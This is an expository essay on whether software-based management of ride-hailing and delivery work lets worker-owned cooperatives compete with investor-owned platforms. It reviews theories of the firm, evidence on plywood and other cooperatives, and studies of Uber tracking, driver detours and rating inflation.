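# Whether automating management makes worker-owned cooperatives competitive

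## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A worker cooperative is a firm owned by the people who work in it. Its members share its surplus and usually have one vote each. A conventional firm belongs to investors, who appoint its managers and keep the profit. The two often compete in the same markets, but conventional firms are far more common in most industries. Since about 2014, some writers have argued that software is removing one reason for this. Apps such as Uber's now match drivers with passengers, set the fare, track the car and collect a rating, work that dispatchers and supervisors used to do. If a program can do the managing, these writers argue, drivers could own the program and do without the company.

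### Who gets what is left, and who decides

A worker cooperative differs from a conventional firm in who holds two rights. The first is the residual claim, the right to the revenue left after the firm has paid everyone with a fixed claim. If a taxi firm takes $10,000 in fares in a week and owes $9,200 for wages, fuel, insurance and interest, the residual claim is the right to the remaining $800. Investors hold this right in a conventional firm, and members hold it in a cooperative. Palladino (2017) writes in *The Best Way to Fight Uber?* that the whole difference between an employee-owned business and any other is "simply where the profit goes".

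The other right is residual control, the right to decide whatever contracts and law leave open about an asset. A driver's contract might fix the commission (the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps) but not how the app ranks drivers or what the company does with its records of their trips. Whoever has residual control decides those things. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who studies online collaboration, considers this right more important than the profit. His essay "The Realism of Cooperativism", which CounterPunch's *Cooperatives* (2017) quotes at length, describes cooperativism as "first and foremost, shared governance" and contrasts it with employee-ownership plans. Under many of those plans, workers hold some of the company's stock but have little say in running it.

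Members can control a cooperative without managing it day to day. Scholz (2014) points out in *Platform Cooperativism vs. the Sharing Economy* that Mondragon, a large federation of cooperatives in the Basque region of Spain, is worker-owned but not worker-managed. It has general managers, though it limits their pay to a small multiple of the lowest wage. So cooperatives also have management overhead, which is what a firm spends on supervising and coordinating work rather than doing it.

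A platform cooperative is a cooperative whose business is an app or website that connects workers with customers. People use the term loosely. CounterPunch notes that they now apply it to two traditional taxi cooperatives, in Denver and Madison. It also notes that Stocksy, a photographers' cooperative that uses the term, is in much the same business as Magnum, a cooperative photo agency founded in 1947.

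Mondragon employed 74,061 people at the end of 2013, and no online cooperative comes close to that. According to *The Just and Democratic Platform* (Schor and Eddy, 2022), the largest producer-owned platform cooperative in North America was Stocksy, with 1,000 members. Uber had perhaps a million drivers in the United States alone. Enthusiasm for cooperatives doesn't seem to be enough to change this. South Korea has thousands of cooperatives and social enterprises, many formed since a 2012 law made founding one easier, yet *Governance and Technological Challenge in Digital Solidarity Economies* (2025) still describes the country's platform cooperatives as "nascent".

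### Why firms exist at all

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why, if markets are so good at allocating things, so much work goes on inside organisations where a boss tells people what to do. Crooked Timber's *Why Coase’s Penguin didn’t fly* (2017) describes the puzzle as why "miniature hierarchies with bosses and subordinates" exist when people could simply buy and sell their services.

Coase's answer was transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and making sure both sides keep them. A passenger on a street corner in 1980 could in principle telephone one driver after another, ask where each one was, haggle over the fare and hope that somebody turned up. A taxi firm with a dispatcher spares her that, but it has costs of its own, such as the dispatcher's wages and mistakes. If M is the cost of arranging a ride through the open market and H is the cost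 of arranging it inside a firm, then firms handle the work where H is below M. A firm stops growing at about the point where one more transaction would cost as much inside as outside.

New technology can lower either cost, so the boundary between firms and markets can move in either direction. In *Peer production, the commons, and the future of the firm*, Benkler (2017) thinks it has moved a long way, and that "collapsing transactions costs" seriously challenge the classic theories of the firm. His best example is Apache, the web-server software. Its developers had no formal managerial hierarchy and no exclusive ownership of what they made, and over twenty years they beat Microsoft in a market that was very important to it.

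Lower transaction costs don't by themselves favour worker ownership over other kinds. Coase compares having a firm with not having one, and a worker cooperative is a firm. Benkler similarly argues that falling transaction costs produced Uber and Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks) as much as Wikipedia-style collaboration, and that the theory of transaction costs alone can't explain why these look so different.

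The case for cooperatives requires comparing H across two kinds of firm. Let H_c be the cost of managing a given piece of work in a conventional firm and H_w the cost of managing the same work in a worker-owned one. The claim is that H_w used to exceed H_c by enough to keep cooperatives rare, and that software has brought the two close together. Neither part of this claim follows from Coase's answer.

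### One ride, from request to rating

Algorithmic management means software doing a manager's tasks: assigning work, setting pay, and tracking, rating and removing workers. An ordinary ride with a company like Uber involves nearly all of these tasks.

A passenger opens the app and enters a destination. The software estimates the route and time, quotes a fare and works out the driver's pay. Then it chooses a driver and sends an offer to their phone. The driver may decline, but on labour platforms, according to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies*, workers who turn down too many jobs get lower reputation scores and then fewer chances to earn. If the driver accepts, the app gives directions while the phone reports the car's position. At the end of the trip, the app charges the passenger and credits the driver.

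Then the app asks the passenger to rate the driver from one to five stars. Jacobin's *Against Sharing* (2014) describes Kazi, an Uber driver in Los Angeles who hated the work and barely made the minimum wage, but told every passenger who asked that he loved it, because his job depended on the stars. Customers therefore do some of the supervising, unpaid. *Platform Cooperativism* (Scholz, 2016) tells the passenger that "you are promoted to middle management, entitled to fire your driver". Uber does the actual firing by changing the driver's account. Scholz's 2014 essay reports that the company could "deactivate" drivers for things as small as criticising it on Twitter, and could cut their pay rates from one moment to the next.

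In a radio-taxi firm, a dispatcher, a rate-setter and a complaints handler would have shared these jobs. The software does them thousands of times an hour at very little extra cost per ride, but people at the company set the commission, the fare formula and the minimum score a driver needs to keep access. The Consortium calls these decisions the platform's "technical constitution", a phrase it borrows from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Residual control in a business of this kind lies in making these decisions.

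### Four premises

Most of the people who have made the case made it in a few pages, as a proposal, and didn't set it out in steps. It seems to need four:

1. Conventional firms won because they managed more cheaply.
2. Software now does that managing.
3. A cooperative can have the software on equal terms.
4. No other handicap is large enough to matter.

The conclusion that worker-owned firms can now compete depends on every one of these ideas. If investor-owned firms succeeded because they could raise capital more easily, and not because of any of the advantages in supervision that economists have proposed, automating management would leave cooperatives about where they were. If the software handles dispatch well but somebody still has to settle disputes, find customers and argue with insurers, a cooperative would still need managers, and it would still have some of whatever disadvantage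 it had in employing them.

Automation could instead widen the gap between the two kinds of firm if only a company with billions of dollars can build a good dispatch system and keep it running. A small group can certainly build a basic version. *Social.Wiki* (2026) describes a ride-matching app that no company owns. It suggests a fare by multiplying the expected driving time by the local living wage, so a half-hour trip where the living wage is $24 an hour has a suggested fare of $12. The rider can change the figure, nearby drivers browse the requests, and the rider pays the driver directly. So far its makers have used it for one ride, which the driver gave for free. The law requires companies that own ride-hailing platforms to hold a licence, and nobody was sure how that applied to a platform without an owner. This is an obstacle of the fourth kind, unrelated to the cost of managing or of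 code.

### Who has argued for it

Mike Konczal made the case most directly in 2014 in *Socialize Uber*, an article in The Nation that HuffPost says he co-wrote with Bryce Covert. He argues that drivers already provide nearly all of the capital in the business, because they pay for the cars, maintenance and fuel. They work individually and all do the same job, so "there's no need for a management class to control their daily operations". The investors maintain the app, but it isn't the major cost and is getting cheaper. Konczal grants that worker cooperatives are hard to start when a business needs a lot of money up front or has to coordinate many different types of worker, but he argues that ride-hailing has neither problem.

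Konczal also answers the objection that Uber spends heavily on things other than management. Much of its cut went on lobbying against the taxi industry and teaching customers to use ride-hailing. Those are costs of opening up a market, and a later entrant can benefit from them without paying, which he calls the "second-mover advantage". On this view, an entrepreneur is necessary only to start ride-hailing.

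Others on the left quickly picked up the idea. Jacobin's *How to Socialize Uber* (2015) said that turning Uber into a worker cooperative would be "surprisingly simple", and Rozworski wrote in *Ride-hailing apps a unique opportunity for cooperatives* that few technologies had as much potential for "easy cooperative management".

Trebor Scholz, who teaches at The New School in New York, gave platform cooperativism its name. By 2016 he was defining it as "democratic ownership models for the Internet", which covers much more than taxi apps. In a 2014 essay, he asked readers to imagine cloning the "algorithmic heart" of a company like Uber and reviving it under different owners. He asserted the third premise, saying of the software that "it's not rocket science", but he had serious doubts about the fourth and worried more than Konczal about the remaining handicaps. In the same essay he listed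 Uber's lobbying budget, its brand, its help with financing drivers' cars, the price of passenger insurance, and a network effect (the tendency of a service to become more useful as more people join it) that might soon make the big brands impossible to dislodge.

Schor and Eddy give the most careful version of the claim. They observe that platforms cut transaction costs by handling payment, insurance and location, matching buyers with sellers, and collecting ratings that let strangers trust each other. They suggest that the same technology may also make democratic governance more efficient. Algorithms and ratings can "take over management functions" such as vetting workers and checking quality, and worker-owners can then keep some of the value that an agency would have taken. They think care work and cleaning are ideal for this because agencies there keep a large part of what customers pay.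 But they say the technology does less for complex production that needs extensive coordination, and that access to capital is still the biggest economic obstacle to the growth of cooperatives, as it was decades ago.

Benkler is enthusiastic about platform cooperatives but, unlike the others, doesn't rest his case on cheap management. He concludes from decades of research on cooperation that members need to talk to one another, share an identity and have a clear commitment to fairness. He doubts that any cooperative appealing mainly to self-interest would survive, "let alone out-perform" investor-owned firms. In an interview for Truthout's *Platform Cooperativism*, he said that cooperatives historically "can compete in markets, but they don't dominate a market".

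So only Konczal comes near to holding all four premises.

### What "competitive" means

"Competitive" here means surviving without continuing subsidy while matching rivals on workers' pay and on price and service to customers.

The claim includes a condition about subsidy because a platform can last for years on grants, and its survival is then little evidence about its costs. Start-up money is different from ongoing grants. Stocksy began with a $1.3 million loan from its founders, repaid it, and was sharing profits by its second year.

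The test has to include pay because a cooperative can nearly always match a rival's price if its members accept less for their work. The Consortium warns of workers who become "their own capitalists" and exploit themselves to stay in business. The test also has to include price and service, because a cooperative could pay its drivers well by charging more or making passengers wait, and then lose the passengers.

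The test is harder to interpret when a cooperative's rival relies on outside funding. Jacobin estimated in 2015 that Uber collected about $2 billion a year from drivers and probably made no profit, spending most of that money on marketing and lobbying. A cooperative that can't match prices set under those conditions still fails the test, but the failure has more to do with finance than with which firm manages more cheaply.

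Under this definition, a cooperative of any size can be competitive. A drivers' cooperative with two per cent of a city's rides would qualify if its drivers earned as much as Uber's, its passengers paid no more and waited no longer, and no foundation or city council subsidized it every year.

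## Whether conventional firms really managed more cheaply

Economists have long had reasons to expect worker-owned firms to be expensive to manage. The best known comes from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1972 that the ordinary firm exists largely because people who work in teams have an incentive to slack.

### Slacking in a team

Alchian and Demsetz start from work that several people do together, where nobody can tell from the result who contributed what. For example, if two people load a heavy crate onto a truck, nobody can tell afterward how much each person lifted.

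Suppose that working hard for a day, rather than coasting, adds $30 to a team's output, and that a worker would need $10 to make up for the extra tiredness. If the team shares its output equally among n members, that worker receives only $30/n of the extra output. In a team of two that is $15, so working hard is worthwhile. In a team of ten it is $3, so each member does better by coasting, whatever the other nine do. If all ten coast, each is $20 a day ($30 less $10) worse off than if all ten had worked hard.

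The team could appoint a monitor to watch the members and dock the pay of anyone who coasts. But monitoring is also work, so the monitor may coast too. Suppose watching ten people properly takes effort he values at $50 a day. As an eleventh equal partner, he would get about $27 of the $300 the team produces, so he wouldn't bother. If he instead pays each worker a fixed $12 and keeps whatever is left, he gets $180, or $130 after subtracting the value of his effort, but only if he does the job well. The workers are $2 a day better off than when they all coasted, so they might well agree. The monitor now holds the residual claim and has become the owner of a conventional firm.

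On this argument, members of a cooperative have little reason to supervise one another because they all share the residual claim. Supervision will be either lax or costly, and H_w will exceed H_c. Alchian and Demsetz expected profit-sharing firms to survive mainly where a boss would find effort hard to judge anyway. Craig and Pencavel (1995), in *Participation and Productivity*, quote their example that a supervisor can direct dock workers loading trucks more easily than a lawyer preparing a case.

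### Why different shares don't help

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem arises even when members don't share equally. Let x be the team's output and s_i(x) the amount member i receives. A little more effort from member i raises output, and the team as a whole gains as long as the extra output is worth more than the effort costs member i. But member i receives only a fraction s_i′ of each extra dollar, and so stops when that fraction of the extra output equals the cost of the extra effort.

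The two stopping points coincide only if s_i′ = 1, meaning that member i keeps all of every extra dollar. The team works efficiently only if this holds for every member. But if the team hands out exactly what it produces, the members' shares of each extra dollar add up to 1, so with two or more members they can't all equal 1. In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border points out that this reasoning covers only sharing rules that change smoothly with output, and he gives a longer proof for the rest.

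An outside owner can solve the problem by taking money away from the team. In the team of ten, the contract could pay each worker $30 if output reaches $300 and nothing if it falls short, in which case the owner keeps whatever the team produced. A worker who coasts then saves $10 and loses $30. A cooperative would find this threat hard to carry out, because if output came to only $270, its members would presumably vote to share it. Holmstrom concludes that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate will have an advantage over partnerships.

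The owner in this scheme doesn't watch anybody, so cheaper monitoring wouldn't by itself remove the advantage. But the owner makes $270 from a shortfall and nothing from success, so he could pay one worker slightly more than $20 to coast and come out far ahead. Few real firms seem to pay people this way. The theorem also assumes the members can see only the total output and work together only once, and most teams aren't like that.

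### Peer groups and hierarchies

Oliver Williamson was more concerned with coordination. In a 1980 article that became a chapter of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he compared six ways of running a pin factory, all with the same machines and technology and one worker at each station. In what he called a peer group, the workers own the stations in common, each receives the average product, and they elect temporary leaders who rotate. In what he called the authority relation, a capitalist owns everything and the employees accept orders within agreed limits.

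Williamson scored each arrangement 1 or 0 on eleven criteria, such as how hard people work, how well they look after equipment and how quickly the whole factory can adapt to a change in the market. He rated the authority relation best at adapting, and he thought collectively owned factories were rather poor at assigning people to suitable tasks. He described the rankings as crude, and they are based on his judgements about hypothetical factories, not on measurements.

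Arithmetic supports part of his case. A group of n people needs n(n−1)/2 lines of communication if everyone has to consult everyone else, but only n−1 if everything goes through one person at the centre. Ten people need 45 lines without a centre and 9 with one, and a hundred people need 4,950 and 99 respectively.

This is an argument for having a coordinator, and a cooperative can have one. Ten members who hire a manager need ten lines of communication, the same as ten employees with a boss. Williamson himself found only a weak relation between who owns a factory and how hierarchically it makes decisions. Of the six arrangements he compared, the peer group was the second most hierarchical in its decision-making, after the authority relation. He also assumed that each arrangement draws its workers at random from everyone qualified, which rules out the possibility that people who work well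 together choose to form a cooperative.

Williamson was replying to Stephen Marglin, a radical economist who had argued in 1974 that factory owners wanted hierarchy for the control it gave them. Marglin accepted that discipline and supervision cut costs, but he denied that this made the factory a better technology. Suppose a supervisor can make workers hurry, which adds $8 to output but causes strain they would pay $10 to avoid. An investor who doesn't have to pay for the strain will want them to hurry, but members of a cooperative won't, because they bear the strain as well as receive the $8. The conventional firm will then have lower recorded costs and undercut the cooperative, even though the hurrying makes people worse off overall. So even if conventional firms did manage more cheaply, part of the saving may have come from strain their workers weren't paid for, though cooperatives would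 still be at a competitive disadvantage.

### Members who watch one another

Alchian and Demsetz hold that sharing profits dilutes the benefit of monitoring. The main reply is that members of a cooperative can supervise each other. Louis Putterman (1984) and Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear (1992) give reasons why members may monitor their peers more efficiently than a conventional firm can. *Why Isn't Uber Worker-Managed?* (Belloc, 2019) summarizes both positions.

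An employee on a fixed wage loses nothing by keeping quiet about a colleague who is slacking. In the ten-member team, the same colleague costs every other member $3 a day. That isn't much, but watching takes almost no effort because members can already see whether the person at the next bench is working. A conventional firm has to pay a supervisor to find out the same thing.

Members have less incentive to monitor one another as the team grows. In a cooperative with 1,000 members, one person who slacks off costs each of the others three cents a day, and most of them never see that person at work. So mutual monitoring seems likely to be most effective in small groups whose members work in the same room.

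Working together repeatedly also helps. If one member of the team of ten coasts and the others respond by no longer working hard from the next day on, the coasting member gains $7 today ($10 of effort saved minus a $3 share of the lost output) but loses $20 on every later day. Coasting therefore pays only for someone who values a dollar tomorrow at less than about 26 cents today. With these numbers, the threshold stays below 34 cents however large the team becomes, so patience can sustain effort in teams where equal sharing alone would fail badly. This works only if the others notice the coasting, however. In a team of 1,000 that produces $30,000 a day, one member's coasting reduces output by $30, which normal fluctuations in business would hide.

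Whether H_w is above or below H_c depends on how much members can see and how much they care, so theory alone can't settle it.

### The plywood mills

The closest comparison comes from the Pacific Northwest plywood industry, where cooperatives and conventional firms made the same product side by side for about 70 years. According to Craig and Pencavel, the first cooperative mill, Olympia Veneer, opened in 1921, and workers set up most of the others in the decade after the Second World War. By 1990 seven of the thirteen plywood mills in Washington state were cooperatives. Each member owned at least one share and had one vote for the board, which hired a general manager. Nearly everyone earned the same hourly wage.

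Both kinds of mill soaked logs in hot water, peeled them into veneer on a lathe and glued the sheets together. Edward Greenberg, who surveyed the mills in the 1980s, thought most visitors couldn't have told the two kinds apart by watching production. Craig and Pencavel also describe the work as fairly easy to monitor. The plywood cooperatives became the largest and most durable cluster in American manufacturing, although the industry should have suited them poorly if Alchian and Demsetz were right.

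Greenberg found that conventional mills tended to use six or seven supervisors per shift and cooperatives one or two. When one cooperative became a conventional mill, its number of supervisors quadrupled. That case is especially useful because it involves a single mill, so differences between plants can't explain the increase.

On Greenberg's figures, a mill with 250 workers and three shifts would need about twenty supervisors as a conventional firm and about five as a cooperative. The difference is 6 per cent of the workforce, which is a real saving but not an enormous one.

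Craig and Pencavel treat the low number of supervisors as direct evidence that members monitored each other. Greenberg separately observed that members helped solve production problems outside their own jobs, while employees at conventional mills worked hard but only at their assigned tasks. The penalty for habitual shirking could also be severe. Craig said in the discussion of the paper that a cooperative could take away a shirker's right to work there, which forced them to sell their share.

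Having few supervisors may have had drawbacks. Greenberg called the cooperatives by far the most dangerous places to work in the industry. Part of the difference in injury rates came from reporting, since a worker with no supervisor nearby could more easily claim that an injury had happened on the job, but another researcher who examined this didn't think it explained the whole difference. Managers didn't always enjoy the arrangement either. One who stayed on after his mill became a conventional firm said of its time as a cooperative, "Before I had 250 bosses." Members also spend time making decisions together, and having few supervisors doesn't show that they spent little time on this.

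Fewer supervisors would be no advantage if the mills then produced less. Craig and Pencavel collected 170 observations on 34 Washington mills in even-numbered years from 1968 to 1986. Seven were cooperatives, 19 were unionised conventional mills and eight were non-union conventional mills. They estimated how much plywood each kind of mill produced from given amounts of labour, logs and machinery, then used each set of estimates to predict what the other kinds would have produced from their own inputs. When they compared the cooperatives with the unionised mills, which were similar in size, the cooperatives' way of working yielded an estimated 6 to 14 per cent more plywood from the same inputs.

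The cooperatives clearly did better in the amount of plywood they got from each log, not in output per hour. Among mills that made only plywood, they produced about 16 per cent less per worker-hour than the non-union mills, although a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

This probably helps to explain why an earlier study by Katrina and Matthew Berman came to the opposite conclusion. They estimated that a cooperative mill produced about 19 per cent less than a conventional one, but they left logs out of the inputs, which makes a mill that uses extra labour to save wood look inefficient. In another comparison, summarized by the University of Colorado Boulder (2017), the cooperatives had worse records on productivity and safety, possibly because they had come to rely more on hired workers who weren't members.

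The economist Alan Krueger, commenting on Craig and Pencavel's paper, pointed out that the sample held only seven cooperatives and that the standard errors were large. Another economist, Henry Farber, noted that the headline predictions had no standard errors. He also suspected that some of the apparent effect of ownership came from differences in product, because the cooperatives mostly made plywood and the non-union mills mostly made veneer. Craig and Pencavel concluded that worker participation brought neither major gains nor major losses in efficiency. The evidence that cooperatives had a 6 to 14 per cent advantage is fairly weak, but there is little sign of a serious disadvantage in these numbers.

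### France and Uruguay

The mills were all in one industry and one region. *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2012) makes a broader comparison, using two French data sets that cover a range of industries, including services. The sample included 500 worker cooperatives with at least 20 employees and 7,000 comparable conventional firms, according to NCEO's *French Employee-Owned Companies Perform Well* (2010).

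Fakhfakh and colleagues used a method similar to Craig and Pencavel's. They estimated separate technologies for cooperatives and conventional firms in each industry, then calculated how much each group would produce with the other's. They found that, on average, both groups would produce at least as much if they worked the way the cooperatives did. The cooperatives were no smaller than the conventional firms and didn't operate at an inefficiently small scale in any industry. This is much better evidence than seven plywood mills can provide. But it measures a firm's overall productivity, so supervision could still be costly if something else made up for it.

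Survival is another check, because a firm that costs more to manage than its rivals should close sooner. Burdin (2014), in *Are worker-managed firms more likely to fail than conventional enterprises?*, tested this in Uruguay with social security records covering every worker-managed firm in the country from January 1997 to July 2009. Excluding very small firms and adjusting for differences in taxation, the 2013 working paper puts the hazard of dissolution 29 per cent lower for worker-managed firms. The hazard is the chance that a firm which has lasted until now closes in the next period. If ten in a hundred conventional firms closed each year, about seven in a hundred worker-managed firms would. After ten years, about 35 of every hundred conventional firms would be left, compared with about 48 of every hundred worker-managed firms.

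Older evidence from France is consistent with this. *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms* covers French producer cooperatives in the 1970s, when many economists expected such firms to fail or gradually become conventional ones as they hired more non-members. Many were still healthy after fifty years, and there was no sign that the cooperatives were becoming conventional firms.

Burdin connects the higher survival rate with more stable employment, and the plywood mills suggest how that might work. Craig and Pencavel estimated in 1992 that when the price of plywood fell by 10 per cent, hourly pay in the cooperatives fell by about 9 per cent and employment hardly changed. In unionised mills, pay fell by about 2 per cent and employment by about 7 per cent. A firm whose members will accept a pay cut can survive a recession that would close another firm, whatever either spends on supervisors.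 So survival is weaker evidence about management costs than it first appears, and a cooperative that lasts by paying less than its rivals isn't competitive in the sense used here.

A cooperative's disappearance does not always mean that it failed, either. Many of the plywood cooperatives have since closed or become conventional businesses, though Pencavel still judges them a success. The whole industry was moving to the American South, and the Pacific Northwest's share of national output fell from 99 per cent in 1960 to 23 per cent in 1992. Some cooperatives ended because they had done well. Olympia Veneer, for example, sold out to a large corporation in 1954 after years of high profits.

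### The cooperatives nobody started

All these studies compare conventional firms with cooperatives that exist. Suppose a hundred groups of workers considered starting a cooperative. In twenty of them, the members trusted each other enough to need only one supervisor, while the other eighty groups would each have needed ten. If only the twenty went ahead, anyone who surveyed them would find that cooperatives are cheap to supervise, even though the cost of supervision had kept the other eighty from starting.

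To address this problem, Craig and Pencavel would ideally pick mills at random, turn them into cooperatives and measure the change in output. They argue that the history of the mills comes reasonably close to this experiment, since most cooperatives copied Olympia Veneer's success and had no special productive advantage. None of the cooperatives in their sample began during the years they studied, so any advantage a mill had at its founding had probably worn off. Owners who sold a mill to its workers usually did so because it was losing money, which would make cooperatives look worse than they are.

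Worker buyouts can also bring the comparison closer to that experiment. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) compares firms whose workers bought them with similar firms that were restructuring under other ownership, using Italian records that link firms to their employees. This deals with the objection that cooperatives and conventional firms start from different positions. But workers still choose which firms to buy, and they presumably avoid the ones where they don't trust each other.

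Cooperatives may also employ different kinds of people from conventional firms. Craig and Pencavel suggest that sharing profits attracts unusually able or hard-working people, but that this can happen only while there are conventional firms to employ everyone else. A single drivers' cooperative could benefit from this sorting indefinitely, but an economy made up of cooperatives could not.

The founders of Olympia Veneer were skilled workers with a common Scandinavian background. Craig and Pencavel found common backgrounds in other cooperatives too. Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe were prominent in Boston's Independent Taxi Operators Association, and the worker-owned refuse companies around San Francisco were largely northern Italian. Craig and Pencavel think that shared values reduce disputes and the cost of monitoring, and that the taxi association and the refuse companies declined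 as those ties weakened. In Boston, later immigrants from the Soviet Union cared more about immediate income than about long-term investment. Krueger objected that their statistics did not measure culture. Farber thought that the combination of a common background and a wish to work together might be rare, and that this could be one reason cooperatives are rare.

One version of the first premise is still consistent with the evidence. Supervision may be cheap only when workers know each other well, and a group of strangers might find it expensive. This would apply quite strongly to a taxi app, where thousands of members might never meet.

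### Supervision as the handicap

Conventional firms do not seem to have managed more cheaply in general. The cooperatives that researchers have been able to study didn't need more supervision than conventional firms, and the plywood cooperatives needed much less. Cooperatives mostly produced about as much as conventional firms from the same inputs, or somewhat more. The comparison is less clear for coordination, because nobody has counted the hours that members spent in meetings, but cooperatives could and did hire general managers.

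These findings are easier to understand if cooperatives were rare for some reason other than inefficiency. In *The labor-managed firm, Oliver Williamson, and me*, Dow (2022) recalls arguing with Williamson about this more than thirty years earlier. Williamson believed such firms were rare because they were inefficient, while Dow thought market failures might be responsible. In *The Labor-Managed Firm*, Dow thinks cooperatives probably have productivity advantages in a range of industries but face obstacles that conventional firms don't. Craig and Pencavel similarly believe that trouble raising capital offset whatever advantage the mills had in production.

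If that is right, automating supervision could even make cooperatives less competitive. Without supervisors, a conventional plywood mill would have needed six or seven fewer people per shift, and a cooperative only one or two fewer.

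## What tracking and ratings replace, and how they change ownership

Taxi drivers are harder to supervise than mill workers. Until recently, nobody from the firm saw them from the time they left the garage until they returned. They also rarely saw one another at work, so mutual monitoring would have done little for a drivers' cooperative. Ride-hailing apps now give whoever runs them a detailed record of every trip.

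### What an app can observe

The driver's phone sends its position to the company, which therefore knows the route, the speed and any long stops. A taxi firm could once learn this only by having an inspector follow the cab. The passenger can also see the route on her own phone and compare it with the one the navigation software recommends.

The record also makes complaints easier to settle. A New York taxi passenger who thought a driver had cheated her could complain to the city's taxi regulator by phone or online, but the process was usually long. An Uber passenger could complain in the app, and the company would check the trip record. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019) reports that Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, while taxi passengers complained about one trip in 6,356.

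Ratings cover things that a map can't show, such as rudeness or a dirty car. In the first half of 2016, passengers rated 73.5 per cent of New York trips on UberX, the company's standard service. To get the same information, a taxi manager would have had to hire people to pose as passengers, and could have checked only a few trips.

Uber then used the scores to discipline drivers. It warned New York drivers with low ratings, and began to consider deactivating them when their average fell below 4.5. Drivers who cancelled too often also risked a warning, a "time out" or deactivation. Previously, a dispatcher would have had to notice the problem and speak to them. Liu and colleagues put the risk of deactivation at only about 3 per cent, perhaps because drivers worried so much about their scores.

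### Detours on the way to the airport

Liu and colleagues also tested whether this kind of supervision changes what drivers do. One of the three researchers worked for Uber, which supplied part of the data.

A New York taxi driver keeps the whole fare but pays for fuel, some maintenance and usually the lease on the licence. The meter charged $2.50 a mile in normal traffic, so a driver could earn more by taking a longer route if the passenger didn't notice and no other customer was likely to be waiting at the destination.

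Detours are hard to measure because the best route depends on traffic and road closures at the time. Liu and colleagues paired taxi trips with Uber trips that began within 15 minutes of them at the same street corner, headed in the same direction and ended at the same place. This gave them 90,431 pairs from the first half of 2016. On short trips within central Manhattan, where a driver could easily find another passenger, taxi and Uber drivers covered almost the same distance. Relative to that baseline, taxi routes were 8 per cent longer than Uber routes on metered airport trips, nearly all of them to or from LaGuardia. These trips averaged about ten miles, so the detour added roughly 0.8 miles to the trip and $2 to the fare. Detours were about 9 per cent for passengers from outside the city and 7 per cent for locals.

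Better navigation seems unlikely to explain the difference between Uber and taxi drivers. On trips between Manhattan and JFK airport, for which taxis charged a flat $52, the difference was less than 1 per cent, even though these trips are longer and navigation software should matter at least as much. Taxi drivers also did not seem to know quicker ways round the traffic. Between Midtown and LaGuardia, the longest of the three usual routes took 5 per cent more time than the tunnel, and drivers who made the journey most often were more likely to choose a longer and slower route.

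There is good evidence that the same people behave differently when they drive for Uber, rather than Uber simply attracting more honest drivers. Liu and colleagues found 1,999 people who had driven taxis in 2013 and drove for Uber in 2016. As taxi drivers, they had taken longer airport routes than Uber drivers did. After they switched, the remaining taxi drivers took routes about 5 per cent longer than theirs. This comparison can't separate the effects of tracking, ratings, easy complaints and different pay. Uber's supervision also doesn't prevent every detour. The 2021 version of *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* adds that Uber drivers took longer airport routes too when surge pricing (a temporary fare increase when demand is high) made the extra miles more valuable.

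Ownership alone wouldn't solve this problem. The taxi drivers already kept whatever was left of their fares after expenses, which was why detours were profitable. In a cooperative with 1,000 drivers, a member who pockets $2 from a detour and costs the cooperative $10 in lost business bears one cent of that loss. A large drivers' cooperative therefore needs tracking and rider complaints roughly as much as Uber does.

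### When nearly everyone gets five stars

Uber's ratings in New York averaged 4.74. A driver whose passengers gave only fives and ones would fall below the 4.5 threshold only if more than one passenger in eight gave a one. Such a score can identify a driver who constantly offends passengers, but it does little to separate good drivers from ordinary ones.

Scores also tend to rise over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online marketplace for remote work such as programming and design. The share of workers receiving five stars rose from 33 to 85 per cent in six years. For ten months, the marketplace also asked employers for a private rating that it didn't show to anyone else. The private ratings fell while the public ones for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 per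 cent publicly gave four stars or more.

The private ratings covered only a short period, so Filippas and colleagues also trained a model on early written reviews to predict a review's star rating from its text. They applied the model to later reviews and attributed more than half of the six-year increase in ratings to lower standards and the rest to more satisfied employers.

The marketplace then began publishing the private ratings in batches, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The ratings started rising immediately, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues think that employers don't want to harm the person they are rating. As low scores become rarer, each one does more damage, so employers become even more reluctant to give them. Anonymity doesn't solve this, because a rating can discipline a worker only if it can hurt them.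 In the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues report rising ratings in five online marketplaces. They suspect that inflation is worst where the relationship is personal, so a cooperative that tells passengers they are riding with an owner might get even more inflated scores.

Customers can't judge some things, however honest their ratings. A passenger can't easily tell whether the brakes are worn or the driver has slept. A customer whose dinner arrives cold doesn't know whether the kitchen was late, the courier was slow or the software sent the courier to another restaurant first. This is the same problem as with Alchian and Demsetz's crate. Other work may leave no record. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) argues that automated evaluations tend to miss mentoring and informal leadership. An experienced courier who spends an afternoon teaching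 a new one would look idle in the data.

Workers also shift their effort towards whatever the firm measures or pays for. New York's taxi meters charged for distance, and for time only in slow traffic. Liu and colleagues found that taxis arrived about 5 per cent sooner than the matched Uber cars despite driving slightly further. Food delivery platforms base the expected speed of a courier's next delivery on the speed of earlier ones. *Understanding Human Intervention in the Platform Economy* (Dalal, Chiem and colleagues, 2023) cites reports that this has sometimes led to fatal crashes on electric bicycles. Members of a cooperative could set a slower target to protect themselves from injury, but they might lose customers to a faster rival.

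### The work that software leaves over

Dalal and colleagues interviewed 28 people connected with Nosh, a food delivery platform in Colorado, in late 2021. Local restaurants invest in each branch and vote on how it operates. Nosh calls itself a co-op, but legally it isn't one and its couriers don't own it, so the study is mainly useful for showing which tasks still need people.

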